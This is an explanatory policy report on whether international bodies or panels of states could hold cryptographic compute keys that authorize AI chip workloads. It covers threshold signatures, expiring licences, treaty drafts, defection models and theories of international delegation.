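# International organizations and their staff as keyholders for AI compute

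## Compute keys and the two kinds of international keyholder

In AI policy, compute means the specialized chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. A compute key is a secret cryptographic signing key, and a set of these chips will not run a given workload without its signature. A keyholder is a person, body or state that controls such a key or a share of one. Several research groups have proposed spreading compute keys among governments or giving them to an international body, so that nobody could use a very large cluster of chips alone. The usual model for that body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. No international organization has ever held a compute key, so any judgement about how one would perform as a keyholder has to rely on analogies and arithmetic.

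### Why put the lock on chips

AI systems are built from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to control because people can copy them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why compute is easier to control. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it uses thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can withhold them and officials can count them and measure their output. Only a few firms can design and make the best ones. They also estimate that data-centre AI chips were about 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so locking these chips would not affect ordinary computing.

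The case for giving outsiders the key starts from the worry that AI could concentrate power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading state that uses AI to speed up AI research and quickly gains a massive technological advantage over its rivals. A company or a faction inside a government might try the same. People who seize power by force have so far needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse. Enough capable AI systems could do much of that work, but they would need chips to run. If the chips will not start without signatures from people the plotters do not control, the plotters will again need other people's consent.

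This reasoning holds only while the dangerous uses need big clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for limits on training compute to work: developers must need large, monitored clusters to build advanced models, and models small enough to fall below the limit must be harmless. Distributed training, which splits one run across many sites, threatens the first condition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have already pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though frontier models are far larger. Running a few copies of a finished model also takes much less hardware than training it did. Compute keys therefore limit what can be done at scale, and to constrain a faction that already has a strong model, they would have to cover large-scale inference (running models) as well as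 training, as Sastry and colleagues intended.

### One authorization from start to finish

A developer who wants to train a model for three months on 50,000 locked chips would first describe the workload. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a machine-readable declaration could state whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights (the numbers it learns), the training data and the user data. The keyholders might also ask for the total amount of computation or the results of safety tests.

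Each keyholder then decides, and those who agree sign. A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to sign a particular message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Several groups have described multiparty control of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues imagined keyholders using signatures to cast digital "votes" and "vetoes", with chips that start processing a workload only once all the parties have signed it. The possible signers they considered included an international body. They called the idea speculative and thought that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. They cited as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorized person to open.

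The last step happens in the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, across each chip. Every block would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as sending a packet of data left or right. One block goes through this cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it does no work.
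2. The block generates a random 128-bit number (a nonce), which it will practically never repeat, and the chip's owner passes the number to the authorizers.
3. The authorizers sign a licence that is valid for that number only, so an old licence is worthless.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is good, the allowance goes up by a set amount.
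5. Each operation brings the allowance down by one. At zero the block stops, and the chip's computations come out faulty.

To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 billion transistors. In the main design, the private keys stay with the authorizers, so the chip holds no secret worth extracting, but the authorizers become a target. Petrie considers both the theft of their keys and the destruction of every copy, which would leave the chips permanently unusable, and recommends backups in several places and a quorum of independent signers.

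Petrie's blocks still fall short of the developer's request. They switch a chip on or off, but Petrie leaves to future work licences that cover only one approved workload or need several independent signers. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an August 2024 memo, expressed hope for prototypes of rule-enforcing chips by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and still placed such chips, and embedded off-switches, among the ideas that need research and lack working prototypes. Multiparty control of training runs got the lowest grade, "speculative". Ansari's open questions about it are partly institutional: who chooses the signers, and what happens when one of them does not answer.

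### Thresholds, expiry and the default

If every keyholder must sign, one absentee can stop everything. A threshold rule, written t-of-n, lets any t of the n keyholders give approval together. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, illustrate the mathematics with five friends, any three of whom can recover a secret number. Say the secret is 6. A dealer hides it in the curve p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x², doing all arithmetic modulo 11 (divide by 11 and keep the remainder), and gives friend number x the value p(x). The five shares come to 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so the first three friends can work back to its value at zero:

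p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3) = 3 − 3 + 6 = 6

Two friends alone learn nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 10 has a curve that passes through their two points.

Reassembling a secret compute key, even briefly, would be unwise because whoever did so could sign alone from then on. Threshold signing avoids this by having each keyholder compute part of the signature from a share of the key. The parts combine into one signature, and the key itself never exists in one place. NIST is still gathering methods. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, ask for schemes whose output can be used in place of that of an ordinary single-key scheme. A chip with one wired-in public key could then verify signatures from a panel of any size, although it ordinarily couldn't identify which members had signed.

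An expiring licence is an approval that lapses after a set time, so the chips stop unless the keyholders renew it. Petrie and colleagues regard this as the only reliable remote off-switch. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop, but a chip whose licence has expired stops without receiving any order. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points to a milder form, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a chip they already have. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes another, which would use existing security hardware and give each licence a compute allowance. The chip would halt once it had used up the allowance.

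Proposals differ on how long a licence should last. Petrie suggests a period of days, to give operators time to restore a broken connection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses three months as an example, for a scheme in which states sign updates to the chips' rules but do not vet each training run. Shorter licences let keyholders exercise control more often, but also create more opportunities for obstruction.

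It therefore matters a great deal what the chips do when the keyholders do nothing. Under expiring licences they stop, so a deadlocked panel or a vacant post has the same effect as a refusal. If the chips instead ran until someone ordered them to stop, a deadlock would amount to permission. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could exploit expiring licences by withholding its signature, which would shut down everyone else's chips. As a remedy, it proposes requiring every approver to agree to new rules but only a majority to extend the current ones. This is only a partial fix, because two members of a three-member panel could refuse the extension together and make demands of the third.

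Under a softer default, chips with a lapsed licence could fall back to a baseline that permits small clusters, or particular workloads that the authorities have already approved. But nobody could reliably repair a loophole in the baseline afterwards, because it would be hard to make users install the fix.

### A secretariat or a panel of states

International organizations like the IAEA have three main parts. The general conference includes all member states, typically with one vote each, and seldom meets. A smaller governing board of state representatives directs the work between conferences; the IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The secretariat is the permanent staff under an executive head. Its members are international civil servants, who are formally barred from taking instructions from any government.

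One candidate for keyholder is the secretariat, acting through its staff. The governing board would set the criteria, and the executive head or a few designated officers would apply them and sign. These people would have no AI programme of their own to favour, and they could build expertise and answer requests every working day. But their salaries, appointments and offices depend on states, including some whose requests they would have to refuse.

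The other candidate is a panel of states, each with a share of the key. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that need signatures from all or a majority of a set of governments, and licences that need a signature from any one of them. The single-signature licence protects users against a vindictive authority but does little to prevent misuse. States on a panel are hard to bully because they have their own money and intelligence services, but several are also the developers or the developers' rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects major states to insist on a veto, since under a voting rule the others could join together against one of them, for instance by throttling a type of chip used mainly by one country. A treaty could also combine the two candidates, for example by giving one share to a secretariat and one to each of four states.

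### Five keyholders, worked through

A keyholder system fails if it approves a use that the keys were meant to prevent (a wrongful release) or withholds approval from a legitimate use through obstruction, deadlock or delay (a wrongful refusal). For example, five independent keyholders might each have a 10% chance of capture, meaning that the party they are supposed to check controls their signature, and a 20% chance of refusing a legitimate request. These percentages are invented, and only the comparison between rules matters.

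Under a 3-of-5 rule, a wrongful release requires at least three captured keyholders. There are ten ways to pick three out of five and five ways to pick four, so the probability is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856

or about 0.9%. A wrongful refusal also takes at least three keyholders, because three refusals leave only two possible signatures:

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.00032 = 0.05792

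or about 5.8%. Under a 5-of-5 rule the figures are (0.1)⁵, which is 0.001%, and 1 − (0.8)⁵, which is about 67%.

| Rule | Wrongful release | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder alone | 10% | 20% |
| 1-of-5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 67% |

The 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 rules both beat a lone keyholder on both counts, which is why thresholds are attractive. Expiry reduces this advantage. With a renewal every three months and a 5.8% risk each time, the chance of at least one wrongful stoppage in a year is about 21%. If the chips instead ran by default until three keyholders signed an order to stop, and each had the same 20% chance of failing to act, 5.8% would be the probability that a harmful run continues.

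All of this depends on the keyholders being independent, and neither kind of keyholder offers much independence. Suppose the five keyholders are officers of one secretariat. Each still has a 10% chance of capture overall, but half of that now comes from a single event that captures all five, such as the arrival of a pliable executive head. The chance of wrongful release under 3-of-5 rises from 0.9% to about 5.1%, and requiring all five signatures only lowers it to 5.0%.

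On a panel of states, the party seeking the wrongful release may itself hold a share. It then needs only two of the other four shares, and the chance of wrongful release under 3-of-5 becomes about 5.2%. If one member is instead a rival that will always refuse this developer, the chance of wrongful refusal rises from 5.8% to 18% under 3-of-5, and wrongful refusal is certain under 5-of-5.

### What "credible" requires

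The 10% and 20% figures summarize many political pressures. A keyholder is credible to the extent that the party it checks cannot raise those figures. A government could try to raise them in five obvious ways. It could replace the keyholder, by removing an executive head or getting its own people hired. It could cut off the organization's funding. It could threaten the individuals who sign. It could win a majority on the board that gives the keyholder its orders. Or it could wait, which works whenever the default favours the side that wants no decision. A secretariat looks vulnerable to all five. States are much harder to replace or defund, but a panel of them can deadlock for as long as one side finds that useful.

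A keyholder must also understand what it signs. Sastry and colleagues point out that signers need to know the relevant features of a training run, while developers will want to keep some of the details secret. They suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, might eventually help. But some of the information a keyholder would most want isn't in the workload. Petrie and colleagues concede that their hardware could not verify who really benefits from a computation, and training a model for a health ministry may involve much the same calculations as training one for a faction planning a coup. An honest keyholder can therefore make a wrongful release by relying on a misleading description, a risk that the 10% in the example leaves out.

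## What AI governance proposals would ask of an international body

Proposals for an international AI body differ widely in how much power they would give it. Some would only have it advise governments. Others would have it inspect data centres or approve individual training runs, and a few would use chips that enforce rules signed by outsiders. Most were not written with compute keys in mind, but they raise the questions a keyholder would face: who decides, by what vote, who can remove the staff, and what happens when a country that hosts data centres defies the body. The more directly a proposal could stop a computer from running, the more it tends to leave the decision to large states rather than a secretariat.

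### Advice and talks in December 2026

So far, governments have set up bodies to study and discuss AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which provides evidence but leaves decisions to governments, first met on 3 March 2026. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, warning that there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

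Even this modest role has led to disputes about independence. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The allegation comes from one outlet's investigation. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a more general problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but that governments will only use assessments that take account of political realities, and that institutions decline when they lose this balance. A keyholder would have the same problem, with much more at stake in each decision.

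Governments also disagree about how large a role the UN should have. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the text would endorse the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, names Russia as the sponsor, so some of the opposition may have been to Russia rather than the UN. Still, only about 41% of the UN's 193 members voted for a text about hosting discussions.

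The United States and China are also talking directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. None of these bodies, talks or proposals involves holding a compute key.

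### An IAEA for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes an International AI Agency with much the same tasks as the IAEA. It would write safety standards for the largest AI systems, check that states and companies follow them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Monitoring could start with easy questions, such as whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, and might eventually include inspections of data centres. The plan has no voting rule for the agency and no procedure for removing its staff.

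The agency's power over a defiant state would come from a separate treaty, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries that make advanced chips would refuse to export large quantities of them to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a stockpile would not protect that state for long. This is a strong threat against importers, but a much weaker one against the United States, which would lead the countries withholding chips. Belfield also thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one that includes China. The agency would therefore have the least power over the two countries that do most frontier AI development. The plan does mention chips that need a continuing signed certificate from another party, which amounts to a compute key, but the certificates are meant for disabling smuggled chips.

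Critics of the idea say that states agreed about the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957 but do not agree about the danger from AI. Belfield replies that the main governments already see national security risks in frontier AI, and that testing will produce better evidence. That may be right, but the November vote suggests that governments could agree on the danger and still fight over which forum should handle it. Critics also object that AI is intangible software. Belfield answers that training needs a lot of expensive equipment and electricity. This answer is convincing as long as dangerous systems need large clusters.

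A third complaint is that the IAEA has failed, but Belfield says that most assessments credit it with building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. A good monitoring record is still only partial evidence of how an international body would perform as a keyholder. IAEA inspectors report what they find and governments decide how to respond, whereas a keyholder would itself have to refuse a powerful government.

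Inspection of data centres also has a technical problem, because states and companies will not want foreigners to read their data. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, propose a way round it:

1. The state under inspection trains a model in its own data centre, on hardware that both sides have examined. The hardware publishes cryptographic commitments, which fix what the data was without revealing it.
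2. The state later brings its records to a neutral data centre that both sides trust, and the inspecting state brings its tests. Each keeps its material secret from the other.
3. Computers in the neutral centre check the records against the commitments, run the tests, release only the results and then delete the sensitive data.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. The tests would have to run entirely in software, and the method could not by itself cover models that use outside tools such as the internet. The owner would keep control of its hardware throughout. This avoids concentrating power in the neutral centre but means the centre could expose a forbidden training run without being able to stop it.

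### Two drafts of a licensing treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want inspectors to approve training runs before they start. The researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps), about a third of the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Sixteen H100 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, and any larger cluster would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

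American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve a run in writing. This is a 2-of-2 threshold rule with the inspectors as keyholders. The previous section's invented figures gave each keyholder a 10% chance of capture and a 20% chance of refusing a legitimate request. With those figures, two independent inspectors would wrongly approve 1% of the time and wrongly refuse 36% of the time. But when the developer is American, the American inspector works for the government that the Chinese inspector is there to check. If the American always signs, the error rates return to 10% and 20%, and the Chinese inspector may well refuse a rival's legitimate project more than 20% of the time.

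The draft would create a secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, to keep the list of permitted training methods, monitor approved runs and order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee it and decide by consensus. Either country could veto any of the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the whole council approved it. Council members would fund the regular budget, and the technical body would have to share all its information with both governments.

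The council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. Recall needs consensus, so neither country could dismiss a Director-General alone. But reappointment also needs consensus, so either country could block a second term.

The draft's closest equivalent to a compute key is remote deactivation, a possible verification method that would let the council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. Because the council would have two members and act by consensus, either country could block the deactivation of its own chips. Scher and colleagues expect that chip mechanisms secure enough for this kind of monitoring will need another two to five years of development, followed by time to make new chips or retrofit old ones.

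A party that suspects cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host state would have 24 hours to grant access, but the council would first have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block a visit to its own territory. If a state went ahead with forbidden work, any party with credible evidence of it could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage the state's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The council would review whether the action was justified. The proposal cites as a precedent the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 on nuclear sites in Iran, a country under IAEA inspection.

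A state that left the agreement would still face the threat of force. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its large clusters or make them inoperable. Scher and colleagues admit that this is hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets nearly the same technical limits but gives a secretariat far more authority. An International Superintelligence Agency, rather than a pair of national inspectors, would examine each training run between the two limits and could refuse it or order a pause. Its council would have the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, each with one vote and no veto. Eight votes could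 authorize a challenge inspection, and ten could appoint or recall the Director-General. The agency would keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation.

The two versions also differ on what happens when approval has not been given. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a developer may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, though states may appeal against excessive delay. In the two-country version, nothing starts until both inspectors have signed. Chips with expiring licences would also need active approval to keep running.

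Of these proposals, the agency version comes closest to making a secretariat the keyholder. It would also require the United States and China to accept that they could be outvoted on their own data centres. Scher and colleagues say that no agreement would be viable without both countries, so they designed their council around the two. Their commentary still contains a stray reference to an "International Superintelligence Agency", which suggests that they started with an agency and later replaced it with the two-country council.

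### Rules that states sign and chips enforce

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on international security, contains the most detailed plan for signatures. The previous section's example of three-month updates came from this report. A flexHEG chip has a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that can report what the chip has done or block what it is about to do. States could use these chips in two kinds of agreement.

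In a verification-based agreement, states use the second processor to prove they are following agreed norms. The hardware does not stop them from quitting. If one state breaks the norms or stops providing proof, the others retaliate, probably by abandoning the norms themselves.

In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules. For example, they might block the training of a model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. No state could suddenly rewrite the rules for its own chips, although a state with its own chip industry could gradually build unlocked replacements. Aarne and Petrie expect that even this kind of agreement would need some inspections, because a chip cannot detect what people do with its results.

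The chips would accept new rules only if a set of approvers had signed them. The approvers would be major states or blocs, whose public keys go into each device during assembly. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Adding approvers makes abuse harder, but it also slows decisions and lets the most risk-tolerant approver block any new restriction. States could instead use weighted votes, but a major state could still have a veto. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state with four could block it alone.

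An international body would standardize the chip design, oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and decide which chips are powerful enough to need controls, but it would not sign the rules.

A signing key also gives its holder a way to cheat. If all the approvers agree on stricter rules but one signature is enough to extend the old ones, one state could secretly sign an extension and keep using the old rules in a hidden data centre. Requiring more signatures for an extension would help, but would bring back the risk of obstruction. Another remedy is to lock each approver's private key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers every signature and blocks conflicting ones. That precaution would make sense for a secretariat's key too.

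Aarne and Petrie take the danger of abuse seriously, and their safeguards vary in strength:

- States could promise, in national laws or even constitutions, to use the system only against genuine threats to international security. The governments making this promise are also the ones most able to break it.
- The controls would apply to specialized AI chips and not to personal devices.
- Operating licences could need only one major state's signature, which, as already noted, protects users but does little to prevent misuse.
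- A ratchet could allow the rules only to become looser. Users would be safe from new restrictions, but nobody could force them to install a repair or respond to a newly discovered danger.

Some states might want the power to obstruct. Aarne and Petrie discuss giving each bloc the ability to disable much of the others' AI compute. They do not expect blocs to use this veto regularly, but it would give countries that are behind in AI a way to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The risk of wrongful refusal is part of what would attract those countries to the arrangement.

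| Proposal | Power | Who decides | Who can remove the staff | If a host state defies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Set standards, monitor, later inspect | No voting rule | No procedure | Other states withhold chips |
| If Anyone Builds It | Refuse or pause training runs | Agency staff, under a 15-state council that votes mostly by majority | Two-thirds of the council | Sanctions, then force by member states |
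| Scher and colleagues | Refuse or pause training runs | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve | The United States and China together | Sanctions, then force by member states |
| Aarne and Petrie, ruleset-based | Sign the rules that chips enforce | All approving states for new rules, a majority to extend old ones | Does not arise, because states sign | Its locked chips still obey the rules, but it can build others |

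### Whether states would stay in

An agreement of any of these kinds is worth little if a major power would gain by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a game between two states or blocs. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one side defects, the other finds out and a race begins. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and q is the first defector's chance of winning otherwise, defecting is worth W(1 − c)q. The agreement is stable when

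W(1 − c)q < 1

They suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe might be 10%. Defecting is then worthwhile only if q exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. They think verification could detect a defector early enough to make odds that high unlikely.

The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and the chance of catastrophe would have to rise to about a third to bring it back to 75%. The inequality also implies that defection never pays once c exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is one-third when W is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/W, which does not follow from their inequality.)

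Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing were given a value of 0.3, the 74% threshold would drop to about 68%.

Getting the leading state to join may be harder than keeping it in. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning the race would value racing at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. It would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions.

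The model does not include a keyholder, but it bears on whether states should want one. Under a verification-based agreement, a state that detects cheating can respond at once, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50%. But everyone still has unrestricted chips, so the agreement could collapse into a very fast race. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state that secretly learned to break the locks could pull ahead while the rules still restricted its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable, provided it is enough to address the risks that prompted the agreement. On that view, states would do better to hire inspectors than to appoint keyholders.

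## What theories of delegation predict, and how they have been tested

States delegate when they give an international body authority to act on their behalf. Political scientists have three main theories of how the body's staff then behave, and each predicts different behavior from a secretariat that holds compute keys. The best statistical evidence suggests that international bodies work better when governments don't interfere with their staff. But this evidence comes mostly from development and humanitarian agencies and measures how well they do their ordinary work, so it offers little insight into whether they could refuse a powerful government.

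### Why states delegate at all

Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, use two properties to explain why states rely on permanent organizations when they could settle many things directly with each other. These are centralization, meaning that a single standing body does the work for everyone, and independence, meaning that this body has some freedom to act without asking governments each time.

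A keyholder would need both centralization and independence. Centralization would let its staff build expertise, and independence might make them more acceptable as referees, since an American developer could accept a refusal from a neutral office that it would never accept from the Chinese government.

Independence can also help states keep their promises. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall (2017) describes a problem of time inconsistency, in which states set up an organization to pursue a common interest but use it for narrower ones when circumstances change. A government might sincerely want limits on everyone's AI training today but want an exemption next year, when its own developers are ahead. Similarly, economists recommend independent central banks because politicians who promise low inflation may later find it convenient to break that promise. Lall points out that this remedy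 is weaker between states, where no higher authority can enforce the rules that protect the organization's staff.

A compute key might fill part of that gap, because the host government could not simply overrule the signers. But a chip cannot detect whether the signers acted freely, so it enforces their decision without protecting them from pressure.

### Staff as agents of the states

Principal-agent theory treats states as principals and an international organization's staff as their agent, much as economists treat a client and a lawyer. The agent knows more about its own work than the principals do, and may want different things. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applies the theory to international organizations, which it describes as bureaucracies that states can control to varying degrees. States can choose who runs the organization,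 cut its budget, and demand reports and audits. Other researchers have studied particular channels of influence, such as earmarked money, staff nationality and vote-buying.

Staff have more discretion when the states disagree. Suppose a secretariat sets the length of compute licences, and two states must both agree to overturn its choice. One state wants 30-day licences and the other wants 90-day licences. If the secretariat chooses 60 days, the choice stands because any change would make one state less happy. The same is true of any length between 30 and 90 days. If both states came to want 90 days, the secretariat would lose this discretion because they would agree to overturn any other length.

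The effect of disagreement between the states depends heavily on the voting rule. In the two-country treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, either state could veto the staff's decisions alone, so disagreement would block a decision instead of freeing the staff to make it.

On this account, a keyholder will usually sign what its principals jointly want. This offers some protection against one rogue government, but none against a group of governments that all want the same wrongful release. Some economists also expect staff to use any freedom they have to enlarge their budgets and influence. For instance, a keyholder might demand more and more paperwork because reviewing it would justify hiring more reviewers.

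### Staff with authority of their own

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore (1999) object that principal-agent theory requires researchers to know in advance what the staff want. Researchers can't just assume that staff want bigger organizations, because many officials of NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organizations.

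Their alternative draws on the sociologist Max Weber. People tend to obey bureaucracies because they accept impersonal rules as legitimate and because bureaucrats have knowledge that others lack. Both sources of authority work best when staff don't appear to be exercising power. UN peacekeeping officials, for example, work hard to show that they are not acting for any great power.

Much of this power lies in deciding how to classify things. The UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee strongly influences who receives that status, and its staff have made life-and-death decisions about refugees without consulting them. A keyholder's staff would similarly have to decide whether a job was a new training run or a small adjustment to an existing model. Over time, such definitions could affect what developers may do as much as any vote of the governing board.

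Barnett and Finnemore also warn that bureaucracies can become so attached to their rules that they neglect their purpose. A keyholder might approve a dangerous run because the forms were in order and refuse a harmless one because it fitted no category. But staff whose authority depended on looking neutral would have their own reason to resist a government that wanted a favour.

This account is hard to test. It explains how certain kinds of behaviour become possible or even likely, but Barnett and Finnemore do not offer laws of the form "if X happens, Y must follow". It gives good reasons to look for both rigidity and courage in a secretariat, but little help in predicting which will prevail.

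### Rules that give way when stakes are high

The United States has about 17% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, but its influence is much greater than its vote share. *Controlling Institutions* (Stone 2011) explains this by informal governance, the unwritten practices that operate alongside the formal rules. Powerful states have attractive alternatives to working through the organization, so they cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts them when they care intensely about the outcome. Stone argues that the formal rules apply in ordinary times, but that other members tolerate occasional exceptions because they want the powerful states to stay.

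The exceptions are possible because the IMF combines a weak Executive Board with a strong management. Stone argues that this gives the United States a back channel to the people who run the Fund. A plan to protect compute keys by giving one director-general sole power to sign would have a similar weakness. It would look independent on paper, but a powerful government would need to pressure only one person.

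Stone predicts that American influence will show up as exceptions to the rules, given to countries that matter to Washington when they urgently need money. He tests this with IMF records of the conditions attached to loans, including which ones were waived, and with five financial crises between 1994 and 2001. Scholars of IMF lending now broadly agree that countries important to the United States get more loans, larger loans or easier conditions, though some think formal rules explain more of this than Stone allows.

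Exceptions also have a downside. Stone argues that the IMF came to favor American preferences so heavily that it lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries. The UN Security Council, by contrast, did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, so the United States bypassed it.

A keyholder might sign routine licences fairly for years and then exempt a leading state in a crisis, or it might refuse to and find that the state had kept some unlocked chips. If there were two leading AI powers instead of one, they would probably have to bargain over exemptions, and might end up trading them.

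If powerful states accept formal rules partly because they can get around them in an emergency, an unbreakable lock removes one of their reasons for joining.

The IMF is only one organization, and the United States has unusual influence over it. Stone later reported that researchers had also found informal governance in security, trade and regional bodies. But they were answering a journal's call for papers on the subject, so neither the researchers nor the organizations they studied were a random sample.

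### Independence on paper and in practice

Testing these accounts requires a way to measure independence. In *The Independence of International Organizations*, Haftel and Thompson (2006) complained that scholars had assumed international bodies had some independence without properly defining or measuring it. They identified features of an organization's design that should make it independent and wrote rules for scoring them. The scores made it possible to compare organizations, but they can miss what happens once governments start ignoring the design.

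Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, measured how independent 54 institutions were on paper and in practice. His index covers whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the governing body's agenda, whether that body decides by majority or needs unanimity, whether members have equal votes, and how much money comes from sources other than states. He scored independence on paper from the formal rules. He measured independence in practice from financial records and a survey of senior officials, which all 54 institutions answered.

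The two scores had almost no linear relationship, with a correlation of −0.05. Almost half of the institutions had at least one governing body that was supposed to decide by majority vote but in practice decided by consensus.

Lall then compared both scores with performance ratings from five donor governments and a network of donors. The average correlation with the ratings was 0.54 for independence in practice and −0.04 for independence on paper. A regression with 293 observations controlled for the number of members, their foreign policy differences and the range of the institution's work. In it, an increase of one standard deviation in practical independence was associated with a move from the middle of the performance ranking to the 74th percentile. The same increase in independence on paper was associated with a move to only the 52nd.

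Success may also earn an institution more freedom. Lall used a method meant to separate the two directions of causation, and practical independence still seemed to improve performance, with a larger estimated effect. But the 293 observations are repeated ratings of the same 54 institutions, whose independence barely changed over the period. They show that freer institutions did better than others, which is weaker evidence than seeing an institution improve after gaining freedom.

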